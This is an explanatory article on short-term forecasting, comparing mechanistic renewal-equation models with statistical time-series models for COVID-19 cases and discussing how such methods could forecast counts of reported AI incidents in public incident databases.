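# Mechanistic and statistical models for short-term forecasts: from COVID-19 cases to reported AI incidents

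## Counts, forecasts and the two kinds of model

Short-term forecasting of incidence means estimating how many new cases or events will occur over the next few weeks or months. Epidemiologists do this for infectious diseases, mostly with two families of model. A mechanistic model is built on assumptions about how events arise, for example, that infected people infect others, so this week's cases largely determine next week's. A statistical time-series model uses only patterns in the past counts, such as a trend or a weekly cycle. Banholzer, Mellan and colleagues (2023) found in *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19* that the statistical models, despite using no knowledge of the disease, did at least as well as the mechanistic ones one to two weeks ahead.

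A few researchers have begun to forecast counts of AI incidents, events in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm, such as a robotaxi hitting a cyclist, a cloned voice tricking a mother into paying a ransom, or a lawyer filing a brief full of invented citations. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses tools from disease surveillance to project incident counts up to a year ahead. These tools are a natural choice because epidemiologists have long worked with late and incomplete data. But AI incidents are sparse, their reported number depends on what journalists and editors notice, and one robotaxi collision does not cause another the way one infection does. It is not yet known whether the COVID-19 finding holds for such counts.

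Few forecasts of AI incidents appear to have been published. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, call incident analysis in AI safety "nascent" and find that existing studies mostly look for causes and general patterns. They name epidemiology, aviation, cybersecurity and shipping as fields where incident forecasting is established, and say it is an open problem which of those fields' methods would suit AI. They do not count existing forecasts of AI incidents.

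### What the databases record

Most of this work draws on two public records. In one, the AI Incident Database, volunteers submit news articles, court filings and other documents, and human editors sort them. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the database's rules, which distinguish incidents from reports. An incident is an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part, and a report is a single document about it. If a news article describes a robotaxi blocking an ambulance and a regulator opens an investigation a month later, the regulator's notice becomes a second report on the same incident.

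Abraham and colleagues counted 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in the database as of October 2025, or between four and five reports per incident. The ratio was higher for self-driving vehicles, which had 565 reports on 75 incidents, or between seven and eight per incident. Forecasting the number of reports therefore largely means forecasting press attention.

The other record is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Software scans world news for it, and language models classify what the software finds. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event that caused actual harm and a hazard as one that could plausibly lead to harm. The AI Incident Database, by contrast, counts near harms as incidents too. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident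 Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents, while the OECD monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Some of the gap in incidents comes from the monitor's wider coverage and some from double counting, because the monitor groups articles that appear within a few days of each other and can count later coverage of an event as a new event.

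In an epidemic, each case is one person, but even a careful editor cannot always say what counts as one AI incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm helped the tax authority to wrongly accuse families of fraud. Nobody knows exactly when the algorithm's harm began or ended, and an editor could defend either one entry for the whole affair or one for every family, a choice that changes the count by thousands.

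### Three quantities in one count

Suppose the number of recorded incidents doubles in a year. AI systems may have become twice as harmful per use. People may have used them twice as much. Or journalists and editors may have caught twice the share of what went wrong. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes all three, which amounts to a simple product:

$$\text{recorded count} = \text{exposure} \times \text{harm per use} \times \text{share recorded}$$

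Exposure here means the opportunity for harm. For self-driving cars it could be miles driven, and for a chatbot the number of conversations.

Their worked example shows how much the factors can diverge. They estimated how many conversations US users had with chatbots while seeking support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of these the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. They also searched the AI Incident Database for matching entries.

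| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share of conversations | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |
| Matching database entries | 2 | 12 | × 6 |

The database shows a sixfold rise, but on these estimates total harm rose much less, and harm per conversation fell by almost half. The remaining factor, about 3.6, is growth in how much the database recorded relative to how much harm occurred. These figures are rough because they apply OpenAI's published figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for the uncertainty, their conclusion that use rose while harm per use fell received a weight of only 58.6%. The amount of harm each entry represents also varies. The 12 entries for 2025 covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances,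 nearly all of them in two entries that summarised a wider pattern.

The recorded share can also jump because one editor investigates a particular topic. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 148 new entries for May to July 2026, up from the 108 that Atherton had counted for November to January. During the later period, Atherton noticed manipulated election videos in Kosovo and worked backwards through the local press. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, so this search accounts for more than a third of the increase.

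A forecaster who only wants to know how many entries the database will gain next spring can model the count directly, without modelling the factors separately. The result is a forecast of recorded incidents that extends the product of three trends, any of which may change. A claim about danger needs more than a forecast of the count. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present incident counts as safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure, and nobody publishes such a measure for most kinds of AI harm.

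### Late entries

Reporting delay, the time between an event and its entry in the record, can last years. Atherton's list of entries for mid-2026 includes a wrongful arrest from June 2021 and a failed earthquake warning from February 2023. Abraham and colleagues found a mean delay of 170 days for self-driving incidents, but a median of one day for deepfake incidents since 2021. A mean and a median are not directly comparable, because a few very late entries can raise a mean substantially, but the two kinds of incident clearly reach the record at different speeds.

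Incidents are reported with a delay, so the counts for the latest months are too low, and a forecast based on them starts from a false decline. The usual remedy is a nowcast, an estimate of the current count that includes events not yet recorded. If past data suggest that 60% of incidents enter the database within a month, and the database now shows 12 for last month, the nowcast is 12 / 0.6 = 20.

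The division works only while delays stay roughly the same. A new reporting law can shorten them, and a search like the one in Kosovo adds a batch of old events at once. The delay also complicates backtesting, the standard way to test a forecasting model, in which a researcher fits the model to earlier data and scores it on later data that are already known. If the researcher uses today's copy of the database, the earlier data include entries that editors added afterwards, so they are more complete than what any real forecaster had at the time.

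### The renewal equation and an autoregression

The mechanistic models in the COVID-19 comparison rest on the renewal equation. It expresses the idea that each new infection came from an earlier one:

$$E[I_t] = R_t \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \, I_{t-j}$$

$I_t$ is the number of new infections on day $t$, with expected value $E[I_t]$, and $I_{t-j}$ is the number $j$ days earlier. The sum goes back $n$ days. The reproduction number $R_t$ is the average number of new cases that one case causes. The weights $w_j$ add up to 1 and come from the generation interval, which is the time between one infection and the infections it causes. For example, $w_3$ is the share of onward infections that happen three days later. Banholzer and colleagues start the sum at $j = 0$, but a forecast has to start at $j = 1$ because the count for day $t$ is not yet known.

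Take recent counts of 100, 90 and 80, newest first, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a reproduction number of 1.1. The weighted sum is

0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.2 × 80 = 50 + 27 + 16 = 93,

and the forecast is 1.1 × 93 = 102.3. To look one step further, the forecaster treats 102.3 as the newest count and repeats the calculation, which gives about 109.1. As long as the reproduction number stays above 1 the forecasts keep climbing, and an error in it compounds with every step. The forecaster has to estimate that number from the recent counts and then guess how it will change.

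An autoregression is a plain statistical alternative. It also predicts the next count from the last few:

$$\hat{I}_t = a + b_1 I_{t-1} + b_2 I_{t-2} + b_3 I_{t-3}$$

The hat marks a forecast. The constant $a$ and the weights $b_1$, $b_2$ and $b_3$ have no biological meaning. The forecaster picks the values that would have predicted the past counts best. If those values are 30, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the forecast from the same three counts is 30 + 40 + 18 + 8 = 96.

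Put side by side, the two formulas turn out to be close relatives. Multiply the renewal weights by 1.1 and they become 0.55, 0.33 and 0.22, so the renewal forecast is an autoregression with no constant and with weights in fixed proportions. Knowledge of the disease supplies the proportions, and the data have to supply only the reproduction number. That should help when data are scarce and the assumption is right. If the assumption is wrong, the autoregression has the freedom to find a better pattern, at the price of estimating four numbers instead of one. Seen this way the COVID-19 result is less surprising than it first sounds, since both kinds of model lean on the same recent counts. (The statistical models in that study are more elaborate than this one; they work on logarithms and allow for the day of the week.)

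The constant matters a great deal for sparse events. In the example above, it pulls the forecasts towards a resting level of 100, because 30 / (1 − 0.7) = 100. The renewal equation has no such level, so after three zeros it gives 1.1 × 0 = 0, and every later forecast is also zero. This is correct for a disease, because an infection with no carriers is gone, but it is clearly wrong for AI incidents. In the self-driving series of Abraham and colleagues, 57% of the months had no incident, yet incidents kept coming back. Any contagion-type model for such data needs a background rate of events that no earlier event triggered, whether or not it also includes self-excitation, the tendency of one event to raise the chance of others soon after.

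### From an expected count to a distribution

An expected count of 102.3 is not yet a full forecast, because the real number will differ from it. The simplest description of the scatter is the Poisson distribution, which applies when events occur independently at a steady average rate. With mean $\lambda$, the probability of exactly $k$ events is

$$P(k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

The self-driving series contains 75 incidents in 128 months, a mean of 0.586 a month. A Poisson distribution with that mean predicts no incidents in $e^{-0.586}$, or about 56%, of months. The actual share was 57%. This one match does not prove that the counts are Poisson, but it gives no sign that incidents bunch together.

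A Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean, but many real counts vary more than that, which is called overdispersion. Infections cluster in households and at parties, for example, and news reports cluster around a famous crash. The negative binomial distribution allows for this with one extra number, $\alpha$. Its variance is $\mu + \alpha\mu^2$ for a mean $\mu$, and at $\alpha = 0$ it reduces to the Poisson. For the forecast of 102.3, a Poisson distribution has a standard deviation of about 10. A negative binomial with $\alpha = 0.1$ has the same mean but a standard deviation of about 34, more than three times as large. Of the two mechanistic models that Banholzer and colleagues compared, EpiEstim uses the Poisson and EpiNow2 the negative binomial.

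The better choice for AI incidents depends on what is being counted. Abraham and colleagues chose the negative binomial because, they write, the variance was 12 to 14 times the mean in both of their case studies. That ratio is impossible for the monthly counts of self-driving incidents, which ranged from 0 to 4, because the variance of numbers in that range cannot be more than four times their mean. The ratio would fit monthly counts of reports better, since a single fatal crash can lead to dozens of articles.

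### Scoring a forecast

A probabilistic forecast assigns a probability to each possible outcome instead of predicting a single number. For a series with few incidents, it might give a 60% chance of no incidents next month, a 30% chance of one and a 10% chance of two. A single outcome can't show whether such a forecast was right or wrong, so forecasters need other ways to judge it.

Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so 95% intervals should contain the outcome about 95% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts. Banholzer and colleagues made weekly forecasts for 51 weeks in six states, which gave around 300 for each model and horizon, although neighbouring weeks are hardly independent. Monthly forecasts of AI incidents give only twelve a year, and even if all twelve outcomes fall inside their intervals, that is weak evidence of calibration.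 If the months are independent, this happens with probability 0.95¹², or 54%, when the intervals really cover 95%, and still about one time in seven when they are too narrow and cover only 85%.

Calibration alone is also too easy to achieve. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequencies every month, whatever has just happened, can be well calibrated and add nothing. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) rewards calibration and precision together. For a forecast with cumulative distribution function $F$ and an outcome $x$,

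$$\text{CRPS}(F, x) = \int \left[ F(y) - \mathbf{1}(y \ge x) \right]^2 dy$$

$F(y)$ is the forecast probability that the count will be $y$ or less. The second term is 0 for counts below the outcome and 1 for the outcome and above, as $F(y)$ would be for a perfect forecast. The score adds up the squared differences between the two, so lower is better.

Suppose the forecast gives probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% to zero, one and two incidents, and one incident occurs. Between 0 and 1, $F$ is 0.6 and should have been 0, which adds 0.36. Between 1 and 2, $F$ is 0.9 and should have been 1, which adds 0.01. The score is therefore 0.37. It would have been 0.17 with no incidents and 1.17 with two. A forecast of "none" would score 0, 1 or 2 for zero, one or two incidents, because the CRPS of a single-number forecast equals its absolute error. If the stated probabilities are right, "none" scores better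 in most months, but it averages 0.5, while the full forecast averages 0.33. In general, a forecaster cannot get a better CRPS on average than by stating the true probabilities.

The weighted interval score, common in COVID-19 forecasting, approximates the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) from a few prediction intervals. It penalizes intervals for their width and for outcomes that fall outside them.

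Forecast scores are hard to compare between fields. The CRPS is in the units of the count, so a score of 0.4 would be excellent for a state with thousands of cases a day but ordinary for a series that averages less than one incident a month. Banholzer and colleagues handle differences of scale by scoring the logarithm of incidence, which measures error in proportion to the count. This doesn't work for months with no AI incidents, because zero has no logarithm. Adding one to every count avoids the problem, but the scores then no longer measure proportional error when counts are small. It is safer to compare a model with a baseline (a deliberately simple forecast, such as the recent average) on the same series.

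### What counts as short

Short-term COVID-19 forecasts cover one to four weeks. Banholzer and colleagues forecast one and two weeks ahead, with a generation interval that averaged about 4.2 days, so their longest forecasts covered a little over three rounds of infection. Much of what happens in that time is already under way when the forecast is made.

For AI incidents, a short-term forecast looks one to twelve months ahead. Monthly counts are often too small to divide further, and without contagion there is no generation interval to set a natural unit of time. This matters when comparing results between the two fields, because good forecasts two weeks ahead don't show that a method works at twelve months. Within a year, a new model can reach hundreds of millions of people, or a company can take its cars off the road. The robotaxi firm Cruise did so in California after one of its cars dragged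 a pedestrian in October 2023, and a forecaster could not have predicted this from the incident counts up to that September.

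## COVID-19 in six US states

Banholzer and colleagues used five models to forecast reported COVID-19 cases in Arizona, California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and New York. Every Sunday for 51 weeks, from March 2020 to March 2021, they fitted each model to the latest 56 days of daily counts and forecast the next 14 days. They summed the daily forecasts into two weekly totals because reported cases vary by day of the week and one of the models, EpiEstim, does not account for this.

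The forecasts were scored with the CRPS on the logarithm of incidence. On this scale, a single-number forecast of 1,200 cases when 1,000 occur scores 0.18, the natural logarithm of 1.2, and so does a forecast of 120 when 100 occur. A 20% overestimate therefore counts the same in a quiet week in June as at the peak in January.

### The two mechanistic models

EpiEstim and EpiNow2 both start from the renewal equation, which can also be run forwards from a single case. *A primer on inference and prediction with epidemic renewal models* (Steyn, Parag and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 for the first three days and a reproduction number of 2. One case on Monday then causes, on average, half a case on Tuesday, one on Wednesday and half a case on Thursday. If the reproduction number falls to 1 on Thursday, perhaps because a lockdown begins, Thursday's figure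 drops to a quarter. To represent a lockdown this way, someone has to supply the lower reproduction number.

EpiEstim estimates that number by assuming that it stayed constant over a recent window, which Banholzer and colleagues set to seven days. It combines the counts in the window with a prior, a distribution that describes which values were plausible beforehand. Steyn and Parag (2025), in *Robust uncertainty quantification in popular estimators of the instantaneous reproduction number*, give the rule. The estimate has a gamma distribution with mean

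$$\frac{\alpha + \sum C_s}{\beta + \sum \Lambda_s}$$

$C_s$ is the number of cases on day $s$, and $\Lambda_s$ is the renewal equation's weighted sum of earlier cases. Both sums run over the window. $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from the prior, for which Banholzer and colleagues chose a mean of 1.10 and a standard deviation of 0.04, so $\alpha$ is about 756 and $\beta$ is about 688.

Suppose a state has 7,000 cases in a week and the weighted sums for that week total 5,600. The ratio of the two is 1.25, and the estimate is (756 + 7,000) / (688 + 5,600) = 1.23. With 70 cases and a weighted total of 56, the ratio is the same, but the estimate is only 1.11 because the prior outweighs the data. The prior therefore hardly matters in a large state at the height of a wave, but it would almost entirely determine the estimate for a series with a handful of events a month.

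To forecast, Banholzer and colleagues drew many values of the reproduction number from this distribution, along with plausible generation intervals, and ran the renewal equation forward from each draw with Poisson noise. They treated reported cases as infections shifted by a fixed number of days.

EpiNow2 makes fewer simplifications. It models the unobserved infections and converts them into expected reports through two uncertain delays, one from infection to symptoms and one from symptoms to the official count. It also adjusts for the day of the week. Because it uses the negative binomial distribution, its forecasts can scatter more than EpiEstim's. The reproduction number can change every day. In the version that scored best, it followed a Gaussian process, which here means a smooth random curve (Gaussian processes are also used below as a separate forecasting model).

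By default, EpiNow2 continues the random curve for the reproduction number past the last observation. Users can instead hold the number constant, as *Model definition*, part of the software's manual, explains. Banholzer and colleagues took their settings for the curve from an earlier study of Germany and Poland. That study kept the reproduction number constant after the forecast date, according to *Learning from the past*, a paper on another way to forecast COVID-19 cases.

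### The three statistical models

The statistical models work on the logarithm of incidence and contain nothing about infection. SARIMA, short for seasonal autoregressive integrated moving average, is the closest to the plain autoregression described earlier. It compares each day with the same weekday a week before. If $d_t$ is the difference between the two logarithms, the chosen version is, in standard notation,

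$$d_t = c + b\,d_{t-1} + m\,e_{t-1} + e_t$$

Here $e_t$ is the model's prediction error for day $t$, and $c$, $b$ and $m$ are estimated from the data. Suppose Monday's cases were 10% above the previous Monday's, $b$ is 0.8, and $c$ and Monday's error are zero. The forecast for Tuesday is then about 8% above the previous Tuesday's cases, and the forecast for Wednesday is about 6% above the previous Wednesday's. With these values, growth fades within days, whereas in a renewal model with a reproduction number fixed above 1, cases keep growing.

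Prophet, an open-source forecasting program from Facebook, fits a trend made of connected straight lines and adds a weekday pattern. Because the data are logarithms, a straight line means constant percentage growth. The slope can change at many candidate dates, but Prophet's *trend changepoints* page explains that a prior keeps most of the changes close to zero. Nextjournal's *Facebook Prophet*, a copy of the program's documentation, explains that the forecast intervals assume the slope will change as often and as sharply as it did in the past.

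One default setting may have hurt Prophet's forecasts here. According to Packt's *Regularizing changepoints*, a chapter of a Prophet handbook, the program looks for bends in the trend only at 25 candidate dates, all in the first 80% of the series. In a 56-day series, the last 11 days therefore have no candidate dates. Banholzer and colleagues do not mention changing this default. If they kept it, Prophet could not have placed a bend at a peak in those 11 days, and would often have projected the earlier growth to continue past the peak.

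A Gaussian process has no trend line at all. The forecaster specifies how strongly the values on any two days correlate, and the forecast follows from the data and those correlations. A common rule for two days that lie $h$ days apart is

$$k(h) = a^2 \exp\left(-\frac{h^2}{2\rho^2}\right)$$

where $a$ sets the size of the variation and $\rho$ sets how quickly the correlation fades. Banholzer and colleagues added together a slow component with $\rho$ = 56 days, a fast one with $\rho$ = 7 days and a third that repeats every week. In the fast component, days one week apart have a correlation of 0.61, and days two weeks apart only 0.14. In the slow component the correlation after two weeks is still 0.97. A sudden surge in the last few days therefore has little effect on the forecast for two weeks later, which returns towards the slower movement of the past two months.

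The researchers tried several settings for each model and kept the one with the best overall score:

| Model | Family | Settings tried | Setting kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| EpiEstim | Mechanistic | Windows of 1, 7 and 14 days | 7 days |
| EpiNow2 | Mechanistic | Reproduction number as a Gaussian process, as a weekly random walk, or by back-calculation | Gaussian process |
| SARIMA | Statistical | Five combinations of lags and differences | One lagged value, one lagged error |
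| Prophet | Statistical | Five levels of trend flexibility, up to 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Gaussian process | Statistical | Fast component with $\rho$ of 1, 7 and 14 days | 7 days |

Prophet did best at the most flexible level they tried, so an even more flexible trend might have done better still.

### Which model forecast best

The Gaussian process had the lowest average CRPS at both horizons and the lowest scores in all six states. Prophet had the highest average, with some very large errors. SARIMA, EpiEstim and EpiNow2 had similar scores between these two. The best and worst models were both statistical, so whether a model was statistical or mechanistic was a poor guide to its rank. Exact values are not available because the study only plots its scores.

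For one-week forecasts, the Gaussian process beat each of the other four models (p < 0.01). At two weeks it still clearly beat EpiNow2 and Prophet, but its lead over SARIMA and EpiEstim was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08 for both). All of these p-values may be too low, because forecast errors for neighbouring weeks in the same state tend to be correlated, and a test that treats them as independent understates the p-values.

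The Gaussian process's lead came largely from periods when cases were falling. It predicted peaks and the declines after them sooner than the other models did. Its pull towards the slower trend would explain both this and its tendency to forecast too few cases overall. EpiEstim tended to forecast too many. In their two-week forecasts, most of the models overshot Arizona's January 2021 peak and missed the decline that followed.

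The models fall into different groups when compared on calibration. The forecast distributions from EpiEstim, SARIMA and Prophet were too narrow, as outcomes fell in their tails too often. Those from EpiNow2 and the Gaussian process were too wide, with too many outcomes near the middle, although their 50% and 95% intervals still contained close to the right share of outcomes. EpiNow2's two-week forecasts were by far the widest, which probably worsened its score.

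EpiEstim's intervals are narrow because the model treats the reproduction number as constant throughout a one-week window and counts every case as separate evidence. In the example above, with 7,000 cases in a week, the standard deviation of the estimated reproduction number is only 0.014. Steyn and Parag tested such estimates on simulated epidemics, where they knew the true value. With default settings, EpiEstim's 95% intervals contained the true value on only 8.9% of days in an epidemic whose reproduction number rose and fell smoothly, and on 74.4% of days in one where it jumped. When they averaged over many possible windows instead of fixing one, coverage rose to 81.1% and 94.4%. Larger case counts made coverage worse because they narrowed the intervals without correcting the false assumption that the reproduction number was constant within each window.

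The software that turned EpiEstim's estimates into forecasts may have further narrowed the range of those forecasts. It can use one reproduction number for a whole simulated run or draw a new one every day. According to its manual page, R Documentation's *project*, the single draw gives more extreme predictions. Daily redrawing is the default in the version described there, and it makes high and low values partly cancel out over two weeks. Banholzer and colleagues do not report which option they used.

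### Forecasting sharp rises

Hospitals need warning of a surge more than they need forecasts that are accurate on average, so the researchers also tested how well each model predicted hotspots, which they define as weekly rises of at least 25%. Each model gave a probability of a hotspot for every week. The researchers scored these probabilities using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen hotspot week received a higher probability than a randomly chosen other week. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

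| Model | AUC, one week ahead | AUC, two weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| EpiEstim | 76% | 68% |
| EpiNow2 | 73% | 66% |
| SARIMA | 77% | 70% |
| Prophet | 82% | 78% |
| Gaussian process | 79% | 74% |

All three statistical models did better than both mechanistic ones, but the margins varied a lot. The researchers left out weeks with fewer than 70 new cases per 100,000 people, which removed 35% of the observations. A quarter of the rest, around 50, were hotspots. With a sample that small, each percentage has a standard error of about four points even if the weeks are independent, so SARIMA's lead of one or two points over EpiEstim could easily be due to chance. Prophet's ten-point lead over EpiEstim at two weeks is harder to attribute to chance.

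Prophet had the worst average score but the best AUC. The AUC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so a model can overestimate every rise and still do well, as long as it overestimates the real ones most. A model that extends recent growth in a straight line will often do this, but its CRPS is much worse whenever the growth stops. The best model therefore depends on whether a missed surge or a false alarm does more harm.

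### Why the two families came out close

A likely explanation is that, as described earlier, a renewal model with a fixed reproduction number is an autoregression with its weights set in advance. Mishra, Berah and colleagues (2020) pointed this out in *On the derivation of the renewal equation from an age-dependent branching process*, and four of them later worked on the 2023 comparison.

The renewal forecast soon becomes even simpler. With a constant reproduction number, the counts settle into steady exponential growth or decline at a daily rate $r$. The EpiNow2 manual gives the relation between the two, which with the weights $w_j$ of the renewal equation is

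$$\frac{1}{R} = \sum_{j} w_j\, e^{-rj}$$

For the average generation interval in the study, a reproduction number of 1.10 means cases grow by about 2.4% a day, or a little over 18% a week. Weekly growth of 25%, the threshold for a hotspot, requires a reproduction number of about 1.13. Steady growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and Prophet extends that line into the future. Mechanistic and statistical models may explain the slope differently, as a consequence of infection or as a trend, but they make the same forecast if they estimate the same slope. The remaining differences are in how each model estimates the slope, how fast it lets growth fade and how much uncertainty it adds.

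Neither family of models includes information about coming changes in behaviour or policy. Banholzer and colleagues say that forecasts of this kind are better understood as projections, which hold only if nothing changes. If a state closes its restaurants on the day of the forecast, EpiEstim and SARIMA forecasts both extrapolate from the weeks when they were open. Human forecasters can take such news into account, which may be why they did better than mechanistic models in Germany and Poland.

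Nash, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) made the same assumption in *Forecasting COVID-19 cases in US states using reconstructed incidence data*, which presents renewal forecasts for 13 states over two years. They estimated the reproduction number from the last ten days and held it constant for four weeks. Errors grew with each week ahead, which they attribute to changes in behaviour and restrictions that make a constant number less plausible over time. The forecasts were about as good when they replaced the daily counts with smooth daily values reconstructed from weekly totals. This suggests that the forecasts depended mainly on the recent growth rate and gained little from the exact daily pattern of cases that the renewal equation weights.

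Banholzer and colleagues did not test this explanation. A direct test would fit two otherwise identical versions of one model, one with weights taken from the generation interval and one with weights estimated freely. They came fairly close to this when they tried three settings for EpiNow2, one of which was back-calculation, which estimates past infections directly from the reported cases. The EpiNow2 manual classes back-calculation as non-mechanistic because it drops the renewal equation and works out the reproduction number only afterwards. Banholzer and colleagues report that the choice of setting changed each model's overall performance only marginally. If that holds for back-calculation too, removing the mechanism from a mechanistic model did little harm to its forecasts.

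The likeness does not hold for sparse events, because a model of them needs a background rate. Mishra and colleagues added one to the renewal equation to account for infected travellers arriving in South Korea, where some days had no new cases. Banholzer and colleagues' equation for EpiEstim has no such term. Forecasts for large US states in 2020 hardly needed one. Nash and colleagues, whose model also lacks a background rate, made no forecasts for states that had reported zero cases in the previous week.

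### Weaknesses of the comparison

Banholzer and colleagues used the case counts as they stood on 1 January 2022, after months of corrections, so the models had better data than any forecaster had in 2020. Some corrections produced negative counts, which the researchers replaced with the previous day's value. The corrected data may have put EpiNow2 at a disadvantage, though they do not obviously favour either family of models. EpiNow2 can adjust for recent cases that have not yet been recorded, but this does not help when the record is complete. The comparison could have come out differently with the data available at the time.

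A smaller problem is that the researchers chose each model's settings by their score on the same forecasts they then used to compare the models. This makes every model look somewhat better than it would on new data. It could also favor the statistical models, since the researchers tried 13 settings for those and only six for the mechanistic ones. But they tried only three for the winning Gaussian process, the same number as for EpiEstim, and the choice of settings reportedly made little difference.

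The scale of the scores may matter more. Banholzer and colleagues fitted the statistical models to the logarithm of incidence, while the mechanistic models describe the raw counts. The researchers then scored all five models on the logarithm, which measures proportional errors and so favors models fitted to reduce them. A score on the raw counts, where the large waves dominate, might have ranked the models differently. The researchers acknowledge that their score can penalize a model for large errors at low incidence, where errors are of less concern.

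The study also tested only five models, a small sample of the large mechanistic and statistical families. It included no compartmental models (which track how many people are susceptible, infected and recovered), no neural networks and no combinations of several models. It also lacked a simple baseline, such as a forecast that next week will have as many cases as this week, so its results show how the five models compare with one another but not whether any of them beat such a baseline.

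The test on sharp rises left out the weeks with the fewest cases. This is reasonable for an epidemic, where a rise from 8 cases to 10 is little cause for concern. But AI incidents always come in small numbers, so we can't infer anything about them from this test. The main comparison included the weeks with few cases, but even in those weeks a state of several million people usually has far more cases than an incident database gains in a month.

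The study by Banholzer and colleagues appears to have no journal version or published reply. University and institute records from mid-2026 still list it as a preprint of May 2023. Despite the objections above, it supports the modest conclusion that knowledge of how the disease spreads gave no visible advantage in forecasting large counts up to two weeks ahead from 56 days of complete data.

### The case for keeping mechanistic models

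Banholzer and colleagues do not recommend giving up mechanistic models. They argue that forecasting is often only one of several aims, and that a health agency also needs to know what would happen if more people were vaccinated or a more contagious variant arrived. A renewal model can address such questions. If a variant spreads 30% more easily, the modeller raises the reproduction number by 30% and runs the equation again. SARIMA has no parameter for contagiousness, so the modeller cannot make this adjustment. Mishra and colleagues similarly argue that time-series methods forecast very well but are largely a "black box", while each part of the renewal equation has a meaning that an epidemiologist can check.

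The reproduction number is also useful in itself, because it shows how far transmission would have to fall for an epidemic to shrink. But people can rely on it too much. Steyn and Parag recall that in June 2020 an estimate of 1.01 was used to justify keeping schools closed in Greater Manchester. An estimate so close to 1 can't show whether an epidemic is growing or shrinking unless its interval is very narrow and reliable. In their simulations, the default intervals were usually too narrow.

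## COVID-19 in Europe and simulated outbreaks in Sweden

The comparison in six US states covered only five models, looked at most two weeks ahead and used case counts that officials had long since corrected. In two studies by European researchers, by contrast, teams submitted forecasts for up to four weeks ahead during the pandemic, before the outcomes were known. A third study used 324 simulated outbreaks instead of the real pandemic.

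### Forty-seven models in one hub

In 2021 the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control launched the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly forecasts from independent teams. According to *The influence of ensemble size and composition on the performance of combined real-time COVID-19 forecasts*, teams forecast weekly cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead for up to 32 countries. They gave each forecast as 23 quantiles, which are the median and the endpoints of 11 prediction intervals. The hub added a baseline forecast that repeated the last weekly count, with uncertainty based on earlier week-to-week changes.

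The hub also combined the teams' forecasts into an ensemble, at first by averaging them and later by taking their median. If five teams expect 800, 900, 1,000, 1,200 and 4,000 cases, the average is 1,580 but the median is 1,000, so one extreme forecast has little effect on the median. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the ensemble alongside 29 individual models and found that it performed consistently well.

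Sherratt, Grah and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on predictive accuracy*, used the hub's records to test whether a model's structure affects its accuracy. They scored 181,851 forecasts that 47 models made between March 2021 and March 2023, and sorted the models into agent-based, mechanistic, semi-mechanistic, statistical and other. An agent-based model simulates people who meet and infect one another. A semi-mechanistic model combines some knowledge of the disease with a flexible statistical part. EpiNow2, with its renewal equation and randomly varying reproduction number, is usually classed as semi-mechanistic, so the "mechanistic" side of the six-state comparison is closer to the semi-mechanistic models here.

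A plain average of the scores would be misleading, because some targets are much harder to forecast than others and the teams did not all forecast the same ones. Suppose a statistical model has an average score of 0.2 and a mechanistic model 0.5, where lower is better. If the baseline scored 0.25 in the weeks and countries that the statistical model covered and 0.8 in those that the mechanistic model covered, the statistical model's error is 80% of the baseline's and the mechanistic model's is 63%. Relative to the baseline, the mechanistic model therefore ranks higher.

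McDonald, Bien and colleagues explain why such ratios help. If a score is the difficulty of the target multiplied by the forecaster's own error, then dividing two forecasters' scores for the same target cancels the difficulty. Sherratt and colleagues instead estimated the difficulty. They put forecasts and outcomes on a logarithmic scale, scored them with the weighted interval score and fitted a generalised additive mixed model, which treats each score as a sum of separate contributions. In outline:

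$$\text{score} = \text{structure} + \text{one or many countries} + \text{country and time} + \text{epidemic situation} + \text{horizon} + \text{individual model}$$

"Additive" means that the contributions are summed, and a contribution can follow a curve instead of a straight line. The term for the individual model accounts for the possibility that one team does well for reasons unrelated to structure, such as careful data cleaning. Without it, thousands of forecasts from one excellent statistical model would count as thousands of pieces of evidence for statistical models in general.

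The average scores of the model structures differed before the adjustment, but Sherratt and colleagues found little systematic difference after it. In an earlier draft, *The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on forecast accuracy*, statistical models forecast deaths slightly better than the others, but the confidence intervals overlapped widely. Models built for a single country also did slightly better than those that covered several, but the evidence for this was weak too.

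The estimates are uncertain despite the many forecasts because there were only 47 models, or about nine for each type of structure. Models of the same type also differed a lot. *Relating forecast performance to methodology*, a draft that covered only deaths, compared 39 models with a median ensemble. Mechanistic models varied the most, from better than the ensemble to three times worse.

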